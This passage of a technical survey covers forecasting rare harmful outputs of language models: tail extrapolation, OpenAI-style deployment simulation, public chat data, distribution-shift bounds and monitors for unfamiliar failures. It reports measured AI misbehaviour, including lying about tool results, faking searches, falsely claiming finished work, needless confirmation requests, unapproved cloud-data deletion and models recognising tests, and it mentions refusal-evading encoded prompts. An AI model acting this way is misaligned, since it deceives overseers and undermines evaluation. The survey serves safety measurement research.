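They describe a random split of the paraphrases and do not mention keeping the paraphrases of one request together. Under that split, the chance that all 25 versions of a request land in the same set is about one in 7,500. It is therefore about 96% likely that all 309 requests appear in both sets, with seven or eight versions of each in the evaluation set and the rest in deployment. The deployment set thus contained new wordings of requests that were also in the evaluation set. Rewording alone can change a risk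 by several orders of magnitude, so predicting the risks of these new wordings was not trivial. But a service also receives requests that nobody has tested in any wording, and holding out whole requests would have simulated this more closely.

Two other features made the test easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so it hardly tested the effect of scale. The "true" risks in deployment were also importance sampling estimates, like those in the evaluation set. If the method misses a route to harm, it misses it in both sets, and the forecast still looks accurate.

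Zero is also a poor forecast when no test prompt exceeds the threshold τ. Even if the roughly 2,300 evaluation prompts had been independent and none had exceeded τ, up to 0.13% of all prompts could still exceed it, by the rule of three. At that rate, a thousand new prompts would have a more than 70% chance of including at least one above τ. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their estimates of judged harm in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, in place of the probability of a fixed sentence.

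### When the line misleads

Extrapolation fails if the tail departs from a straight line beyond the range the test covered. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast is too high when the tail is lighter than the line implies, as with scores that have an upper limit, and too low when it is heavier. They looked for both errors in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. With a test of 5,000 prompts and a deployment of 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores, including answer length and toxicity.

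A different check gave the opposite result. For eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a reply to a toxic WildChat prompt would begin with an offensive word. All eleven forecasts were too low, by factors of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend by model size. These figures are unfavorable to the method because they come from tests of only 44 prompts, which made the "tail" of ten scores almost a quarter of the data, and because each factor is for the deployment size at which that model's forecast did worst. In the five-score comparison, a similar offensive-word score gave forecasts that were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that a forecast will overestimate the risk.

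A rare kind of prompt is a harder problem than a bend. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual encoding that gets round the model's refusals every time. If such prompts make up a share ε of the traffic, the chance that a test of m prompts contains none while a deployment of N contains at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ · [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

With 1,000 test prompts and a million in deployment, this is 99%. The tester in the worked example would forecast a worst risk of 18%, but the true value would be 100%. The ten highest scores would give no warning, because all ten come from ordinary prompts. A test would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one encoded prompt, and about a million to include the ten needed for the line.

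Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to show the extreme tail. They propose modeling whether the set is large enough, testing how well each of the three extreme-value distributions fits, and adding uncertainty estimates. These steps would help with a curved tail, but they would not reveal a kind of prompt that is absent from the data.

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and very small differences can make the forecast wrong. If two prompts in every million switch from harmless to nearly always harmful, the traffic as a whole looks the same by standard measures of statistical difference, but the risk of the worst prompt in a million is now close to 100%. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two of those measures can be arbitrarily small while the forecast is wrong by any chosen amount. They also give a condition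 that would limit the error, which is that high-risk prompts become at most ρ times as common. The tester can then read the line at ρn instead of n, but someone has to justify the value of ρ. With ρ = 10, the forecast for a million prompts in the worked example rises from 18% to 34%.

Jones and colleagues leave such shifts to later work. They argue that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and that developers can build test sets from earlier usage or a small beta release. They concede that adversaries may adapt to the model and that users may find new applications for it.

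The remaining gap is scale. The deployments in their experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean measuring a billion queries. They expect larger forecasts to work too, since a billion is only slightly further along a logarithmic axis, but any error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast as the distance grows. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion also brings in the kinds of prompt that occur once in ten million or once in a hundred million, and an experiment with 100,000 queries provides almost no evidence about those.

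### Changing the model, or simulating the tail

If risks on common prompts carry little information about risks on rare ones, no forecaster can succeed from common prompts alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and a few specially optimized attacks served as the rare prompts. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. In early training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, the models stopped working properly and replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training left the model working normally and cut the error by a factor of about 3. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and training addressed only kinds of prompts that the researchers could supply.

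Other researchers try to reach the tail instead of extrapolating to it. In the forerunner of this work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) generated prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random strings of Spanish words or Python code, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true frequencies by running about four billion random prompts from each distribution through each of three very small models. These frequencies lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model runs.

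Importance sampling, applied here to prompts instead of answers, gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the model's internal scores was less accurate, but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual examples of the failure, and some failures may be too hard to find by search.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a stepwise method and a new way of scoring estimates of very small probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the stepwise idea to complete answers. Its program, RareTrap, starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, and makes small random changes to them to find more prompts whose answers are at least as extreme. It then repeats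 the selection with a higher threshold. The program estimates the probability by multiplying the shares kept in each round, so three rounds that each keep the top tenth reach prompts that occur once in a thousand.

RareTrap needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on closed systems. Eshra and colleagues ran it on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The method does not require a straight tail, but it does need a formula that can produce new prompts on demand. Their formula turns random numbers into sequences of tokens that are nothing like real users' messages, and they state that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. Fitting a line to the risks of real prompts starts from the right distribution but has to guess at the part nobody has seen.

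### Updating the forecast during deployment

Jones and colleagues point out that forecasting can continue after release. An operator could measure the risks of incoming prompts, track how close the highest has come to a limit, and use the line to estimate how much longer the service can run before a prompt is likely to exceed that limit. In the worked example, a service with 10 million queries a day should expect a prompt with a risk above 50% about once every nine days. Live prompts also come from the current distribution, and as they accumulate, the operator can check whether the tail is still straight.

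Such monitoring can give a warning before any harm occurs. A new prompt with a risk of 20% gets a harmless answer four times out of five, and an operator who measures that risk learns of the danger even when the answer is harmless. A prompt that nearly always gets a harmful answer leaves no time for a warning, because its first answer will probably be harmful.

The measurements also take a lot of computation. Sampling 1,000 answers to each of 10 million daily prompts would mean generating 10 billion extra answers a day. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping a prompt as soon as it is clearly not among the riskiest, or using importance sampling. An operator could also measure a random 1% of the traffic, but would then measure, on average, only one in every 100 prompts of a rare and dangerous kind.

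## Using real conversations to stand in for future use

To estimate a service's average risk, a tester needs prompts from D, the distribution the service will face, but those prompts do not exist before release. Engineers of telephone systems dealt with the same problem by listing what customers would do and how often. A chatbot's developer cannot write such a list, but it can reuse conversations that people had with the previous model.

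### The operational profile

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to determine a system's operational profile, a quantitative description of how people will use it. Developers then divide their work and tests among the system's functions according to how often customers need each one.

The profile lists operations and their probabilities, which add up to 1. StickyMinds, a website for software testers, describes an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when complete, such as processing a fax call. Musa (1999) gives part of the profile for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding system. An answered voice call with no pager involved has a probability of 0.18, an unanswered one has 0.17, and a fax call has 0.15.

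Engineers first identify who or what can start an operation. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) lists types of users, external systems and the system itself. For Fone Follower, these include the subscriber and the telephone network. The engineers then list the operations each can start and estimate how often each operation occurs, for example from records of an earlier version. Fax calls make up 15% of operations in the Fone Follower profile, so a fault that breaks every fax call and nothing else would make 15% of operations fail.

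That calculation sums frequency times risk, so an operational profile is the same thing as a prompt distribution. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same sum for image classifiers. In their simplest example, each input is two numbers. They divide the possible inputs into 62,500 small cells and estimate how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the program gets them wrong. With real images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so they compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and check only the most frequent cells. They also warn that developers often collect equal amounts of data for every category, and such data doesn't show how common each category is in use.

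By 2021, testing by operational profile was established practice for ordinary software and had industry standards behind it. Dong, Huang and colleagues wrote that year, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, that it was still in its infancy for machine learning. They knew of only two studies that explicitly took the profile into account in testing.

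Free text is even harder to list. An entry such as "answer a health question" would cover prompts with very different risks, since rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude. Finer entries would soon become too numerous for an engineer to list. But a tester who only wants the average risk can use a random sample of real prompts instead.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

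OpenAI has built a forecasting method called deployment simulation on such samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

Suppose a developer is about to replace model Y with model X. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and deletes everything after each one. X then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. They write grading instructions for every category and freeze them. The forecast is the share of answers that a judge flags using those instructions. After release, the same judge labels a sample of X's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

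Generating one new answer per prompt gives the most precise estimate of average risk for a given number of answers. The result is a rate per answer, not per conversation or per user. It also covers only one step of each conversation. The earlier answers are Y's, and nobody sees how the user would have replied to X. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

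They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All came from the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine concerned awareness of being tested and misaligned behavior, such as inventing the results of a tool.

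GPT-5 Thinking was the judge both before and after release, so the comparison shows how well the simulation predicts the judge's labels, not whether those labels are right. If the judge missed half of all harmful answers in both samples, both measured rates would be half the true rates, and the forecast could still match the rate measured after release.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine of the disallowed-content categories with real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To convert the test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models.

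### How the forecasts turned out

These are seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
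| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result was its forecast for lying about tools. It predicted a threefold increase, and the actual rate was within 5% of the forecast. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled and was 21 times higher than forecast. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

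Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

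The formal test gave the same result. Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of flagged answers. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three. The score gives most weight to common faults and large forecasting errors, so three categories dominate it. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools and lost about as much on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

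The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. Considering only the first group favors the simulation, because the rival method forecasts no change and so must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category in that group. A developer also does not know before release which rates will change.

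For many decisions, it is enough to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Over the three releases, the rate of a disallowed-content category covered by the Challenging Prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where none of the models failed any of the difficult prompts, so the test could not register a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right for 84% of large changes.

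The simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7, a mistake that had favored the simulation. The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. On April 20 they replaced it with forecasts from a more realistic simulation, and on April 21 they first looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table were therefore blind, but some of the work behind them was done after the release.

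The audit for unknown faults has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, they audited real conversations and found nothing new. If the audit notices every fault that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and there are at most ten new kinds of fault, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. However, one success is weak evidence that the audit notices every fault that common.

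### An unfaithful copy of the service

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts have changed, or because the simulated service differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes with an extra run, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own deployment. Let r(X→Y) be the rate at which the judge flags X's answers to prompts from Y's conversations, and r(X) the rate in X's real deployment. Then

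r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] · [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast's error. The first bracket compares two sources of prompts, using the same model and simulation. The second bracket uses prompts from the same deployment, so a ratio far from 1 points to a fault in the simulation. The two errors can also cancel. If the change in prompts doubles the rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right even though both steps introduced errors.

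Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the service, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated answers differently from the production software, which they say they have since fixed. The result is encouraging for using old prompts, but it covers only a few months between two similar models. They warn against treating it as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

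Prompts and behavior also drift while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions and other adjustments during deployment may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled prompts from a long period for broad coverage, but they now think that sampling from the most recent weeks might have been better.

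Agents are harder to simulate than chats because their actions have effects outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers. Testers can rarely recreate all of that, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original series of actions, a copy of the code from that moment and a database of past tool responses, as well as read-only access to network services.

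To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. But they had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the detector over eight rounds, and a better detector might still find differences.

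### Prompts that do not look like a test

Replayed conversations have another advantage. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, which would make a test's results misleading. Williams and colleagues measured the signs of this in GPT-5.2:

| Source of the answers | Detector calls it a test | Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | Model reasons about how it is graded or monitored |
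|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read each conversation afresh. It was fairly crude, relying largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework. Even so, almost any ordinary safety test would be easier for a model to recognize than a replayed conversation. The columns about reasoning count only what the model writes down, so they miss cases where the model recognized a test without mentioning it.

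### WildChat as a public substitute

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to find out what an outsider could do. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final response for 100,000 of these conversations.

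Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to someone with no other evidence, but it would be a weak basis for choosing between two models.

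A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. With a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the actual rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Leaving it out raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

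WildChat is least accurate for faults that arise when a model uses tools or does longer jobs. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll consider six categories most relevant to such work, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. That figure must use a different scale from the average factor of 3.6, since the six make up most of the misalignment categories behind that average. The weakness is still serious, because the four faults named here were the most common in GPT-5.4's real use.

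A public set of prompts also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that behavior in ordinary chats is related to dangerous tendencies, or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but that judge was o3, also an OpenAI model, so the check does little to settle the worry.

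### Forecasts in system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 included experimental estimates of disallowed content in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents deployment simulation as a better-validated method and uses it for Sol, the largest of three new models. For example, OpenAI forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers in ChatGPT will violate the harassment policy.

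The card compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates. If both simulated rates are half the real ones, their ratio is still right, although the absolute forecasts are too low. OpenAI expected the overall amount of disallowed content to stay about the same. It expected sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and harmful responses on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. The test behind these statements has up to a 10% chance of marking an unchanged category as changed, and OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories it tested.

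OpenAI checked the simulation by having GPT-5.5 answer prompts from its own deployment and comparing the results with its real answers. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. This tests how well the simulation copies the service, but not whether the earlier forecasts came true. For the GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI says a fair comparison with real rates is not feasible because the simulation has changed too much since they were made. A developer that keeps improving its method will keep having this problem unless it also saves the old version and reruns it after release.

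The card contains one rough check for coding agents. In simulations of OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI monitored the model's actual internal use, it saw increases of similar size.

For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The near-perfect match between simulated and real conversations that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT therefore did not hold for a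 newer model on coding tasks. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This comparison helps, but it cannot exclude cases in which a model noticed the test and did not write it down. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about its internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

### Whose conversations are missing

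The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software could not process them. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT leave out conversations that include images or other media.

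The missing users probably differ from the rest. Someone with an embarrassing medical question has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat, and a company that uses the API may write its own standing instructions and send thousands of documents a day. Suppose half of all answers go to people in the sample and half to people outside it, and the rate of harmful answers is 10 per 100,000 for the first group and 100 per 100,000 for the second. A perfect forecast for the sample would be 10 per 100,000, but the rate for the whole service would be 55. Sampling more conversations from the same users would make the estimate of 10 more precise but would not bring it closer to 55.

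Old conversations also include only what people asked an older model to do. If a new model can run a small business or operate a laboratory robot, its users will send requests that don't appear in the old logs. New tools, news events and the school year change the mix of prompts as well.

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of containing the failure, but in a service with 100 million daily conversations, it would occur about ten times a day.

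Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for this with weights, as in importance sampling. The logs of a large service may well contain the relevant prompts, but they are hard to find among billions of others. A classifier that needs little compute could pick out conversations about weapons or self-harm for closer study, but it would miss failures triggered by something nobody thinks of as dangerous.

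## What happens to a risk bound when prompts change

A risk bound describes one distribution of prompts and one version of a system. After release, both can change. The average risk can rise because dangerous prompts become more common or because the same prompts become more dangerous. Four kinds of change call for different remedies:

| Change | Example | What the old test still shows |
|---|---|---|
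| The mix of known prompts | Health questions double during a flu epidemic | The risk of each kind of prompt |
| New kinds of prompt | Users begin to paste in DNA sequences | Nothing about the new prompts |
| Use that the release itself causes | People bring harder problems to a more capable model | The new model's risk on the old prompts |
| The system behind the service | The operator replaces a safety filter | How often each prompt occurred |

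### Formulas for a changed mix

Let P be the distribution of prompts in the test and Q the distribution in later use. If the per-prompt risks have not changed, the tester can estimate the new average risk from the old test by giving each prompt a weight of Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as common it has become:

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · p(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · p(x)

This is importance sampling applied to prompts. Suppose sensitive prompts rise from 0.1% to 1% of the mixed service's traffic. Each sensitive prompt in the test then gets a weight of 10, and each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 0.991. The average risk rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, about ninefold, and the service produces about ten harmful outputs a day instead of one.

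The accuracy of reweighting depends on how well the test covers the prompts seen in deployment. A test of 10,000 prompts contains about ten sensitive ones, and after reweighting those ten account for 99% of the risk. If a kind of prompt had no chance of appearing in the test, P(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. The sum over test prompts then omits that kind, however dangerous it is, and the omission can't be detected from the estimate.

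Worst-case formulas require less knowledge of Q. One uses the total variation distance, the share of traffic that someone would have to replace to turn P into Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

A per-prompt risk lies between 0 and 1, so the worst possible replacement swaps harmless prompts for ones that always produce harm. Therefore

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + TV(P, Q)

This holds even for prompts that the test could not contain. But in the example the distance is 0.009, so the formula only guarantees an average risk below about 0.9%, which is 8,900 times the true value. The bound would stay near one in a million only if no more than about one prompt in a million changed, and nobody could measure so small a distance between two collections of text. The bound is tighter if the tester can prove a limit on the risk of every prompt. With a limit of 10⁻⁴, the distance adds only 0.009 × 10⁻⁴, and the bound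 matches the true value. However, such a limit is a much stronger claim than a bound on the average.

For rare harms, a limit on ratios works better. If no prompt becomes more than Γ times as common, then Q(x) ≤ Γ · P(x) for every x, and

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) · p(x) ≤ Γ · Σ P(x) · p(x) = Γ · R(P)

In the example, Γ is 10 and the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, only 9% above the true value. Supporting an average risk below 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 27 million clean trials if the traffic stays the same, but 270 million if the bound must allow in advance for any prompt becoming ten times as common.

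A tester who knows how the risk is spread over the prompts can get a slightly tighter bound. In the most harmful shift that Γ permits, the riskiest 1/Γ of the test distribution becomes Γ times as common and makes up all the traffic. The worst possible average risk is therefore the mean risk over that fraction, which is CVaR again. With Γ = 100, this is 10⁻⁵ for the mixed service. The even service stays at 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ however the mix of prompts changes, because all its prompts are equally risky.

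Someone has to justify the value of Γ, just as Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts of the worst prompt need a justified ρ. A user who deliberately picks dangerous prompts can make it enormous, and a prompt that the test could not contain makes it infinite. If a share η of the new traffic consists of such prompts and Γ covers the rest, the bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ Γ · R(P) + η

With Γ = 10 and one new prompt in 100,000, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the new prompts contribute nine tenths of it.

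### How far real prompts move

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured shifts among the English prompts in WildChat. Their framework, LENS, compares two sets of prompts in each of 192 settings. The two sets come from different periods in 64 settings, from different user groups in 56 (defined by when users first appeared and how much they wrote), and from different places in 72, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

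They fine-tuned three small open models on prompts and answers from one set and tested them on prompts from the other. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on data from the same period, group or place as the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better answer. MAUVE, the similarity score in the table, is close to 1 when two collections of text look alike. Randomly chosen sets of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

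| Kind of shift | Similarity (MAUVE) | Model trained on other data loses | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum highlight that models lost an average of 73% of comparisons across all the settings, against opponents trained on exactly the right kind of data. This figure measures how often the models' answers were worse, not how much worse they were or whether they were harmful. When only the period differed, the model trained on older data lost only slightly more often than it won. That comparison was easier for it because its opponent's training data covered the earlier months as well as the later ones.

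The results also suggest that a single distance can be a misleading measure of shift. Prompts from different user groups looked more alike than prompts from different periods, but the losses between groups were twice as high. The overlap in training data may explain part of this. The MAUVE scores also can't supply the Γ that a risk bound needs, because each came from 1,000 prompts per set, too few to show a change in a rare kind of prompt.

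Use may change because people build language models into routine tasks. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer, with explicit instructions about format. Heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly, which suggests this kind of routine use. A single company that automates such a task could change the mix of a service's traffic within a day.

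### Estimating the weights from unlabeled prompts

An operator often has prompts from the new distribution but no labels for the answers. Zollo and colleagues extend Prompt Risk Control to this case. In their example, a hospital wants a model to summarize its doctors' notes. The summaries the hospital has from another hospital come with scores, but its own notes do not, and the mix of illnesses differs by season.

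The method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier puts the odds that an input is new at ten to one, that input is about ten times as common in the new data as in the old. This ratio is the input's weight. The method puts a confidence interval around each weight and uses the midpoint, ŵ(x). It then keeps each old example with probability ŵ(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the largest weight. The remaining examples resemble a sample from the new distribution, so the operator can compute the usual bounds from them. A final correction allows for error in the weights.

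The drawback is a smaller sample, because only about one example in b is kept. In the mixed service b is 10, so 27 million clean trials become 2.7 million, which give a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, the same as the bounded-ratio formula.

Zollo and colleagues tried the method on a chatbot with 40,000 scored queries from the data set for helpful and harmless assistants. The new distribution was 38,961 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Without correction, the scored queries gave an upper bound of 0.00078 on the median toxicity score. The actual median on the hostile queries was 0.00083, so that bound failed. The corrected bound, 0.01541, held but was almost 19 times the actual value. It allowed a 5% chance of error for the weights and another 5% for the rest of the procedure, so its confidence level was 90%. A bound on the median also sets no limit on the scores of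 the more toxic half of the answers.

The method assumes that the answer to a given input is as risky as before and that the interval around every weight is correct. The second assumption is hard to defend for rare prompts. If the old data contain no encoded requests, the classifier may recognize the new ones easily, but the method has no old examples it can keep to represent them.

### Detecting unfamiliar prompts

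Reweighting cannot account for a new kind of prompt, but an operator can try to detect such prompts as they arrive. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They needed failures that were absent from a monitor's training data, which are hard to find for commercial monitors trained on huge safety data sets. So they trained their own guard models (classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe) on data that left out seven known kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, lies about failed tool calls and extreme flattery.

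With the alarm threshold set to rarely flag safe conversations of a familiar kind, a guard model caught 39% of the unfamiliar failures on average. Adding two detectors of unfamiliar text raised the share to 45%. One uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. The other measures how far the model's activations are from those that the training data produced. Adding the detectors helped more than replacing the guard model with one 20 times as large, but more than half of the failures were still missed.

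An operator therefore can't set η, the bound's term for the share of new prompts, equal to the share of traffic that a detector flags. Three of the seven test sets also paired ordinary prompts with unusual answers, and a detector that reads only prompts would have no basis for flagging those pairs.

Unfamiliar prompts can also be harmless. Feng and colleagues tested whether the detector wrongly flags such prompts by including safe conversations translated into Swahili, and they suggest adding harmless unfamiliar conversations to the training data so that it learns to accept them. Until that is done, a service would get these false alarms whenever it opened in a new country, and someone would have to review them.

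### Correcting a threshold after each error

The methods so far rely mostly on a test run before the shift. Online conformal methods instead use feedback collected during deployment. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) study an online conformal rule that they trace to Gibbs and Candès (2021).

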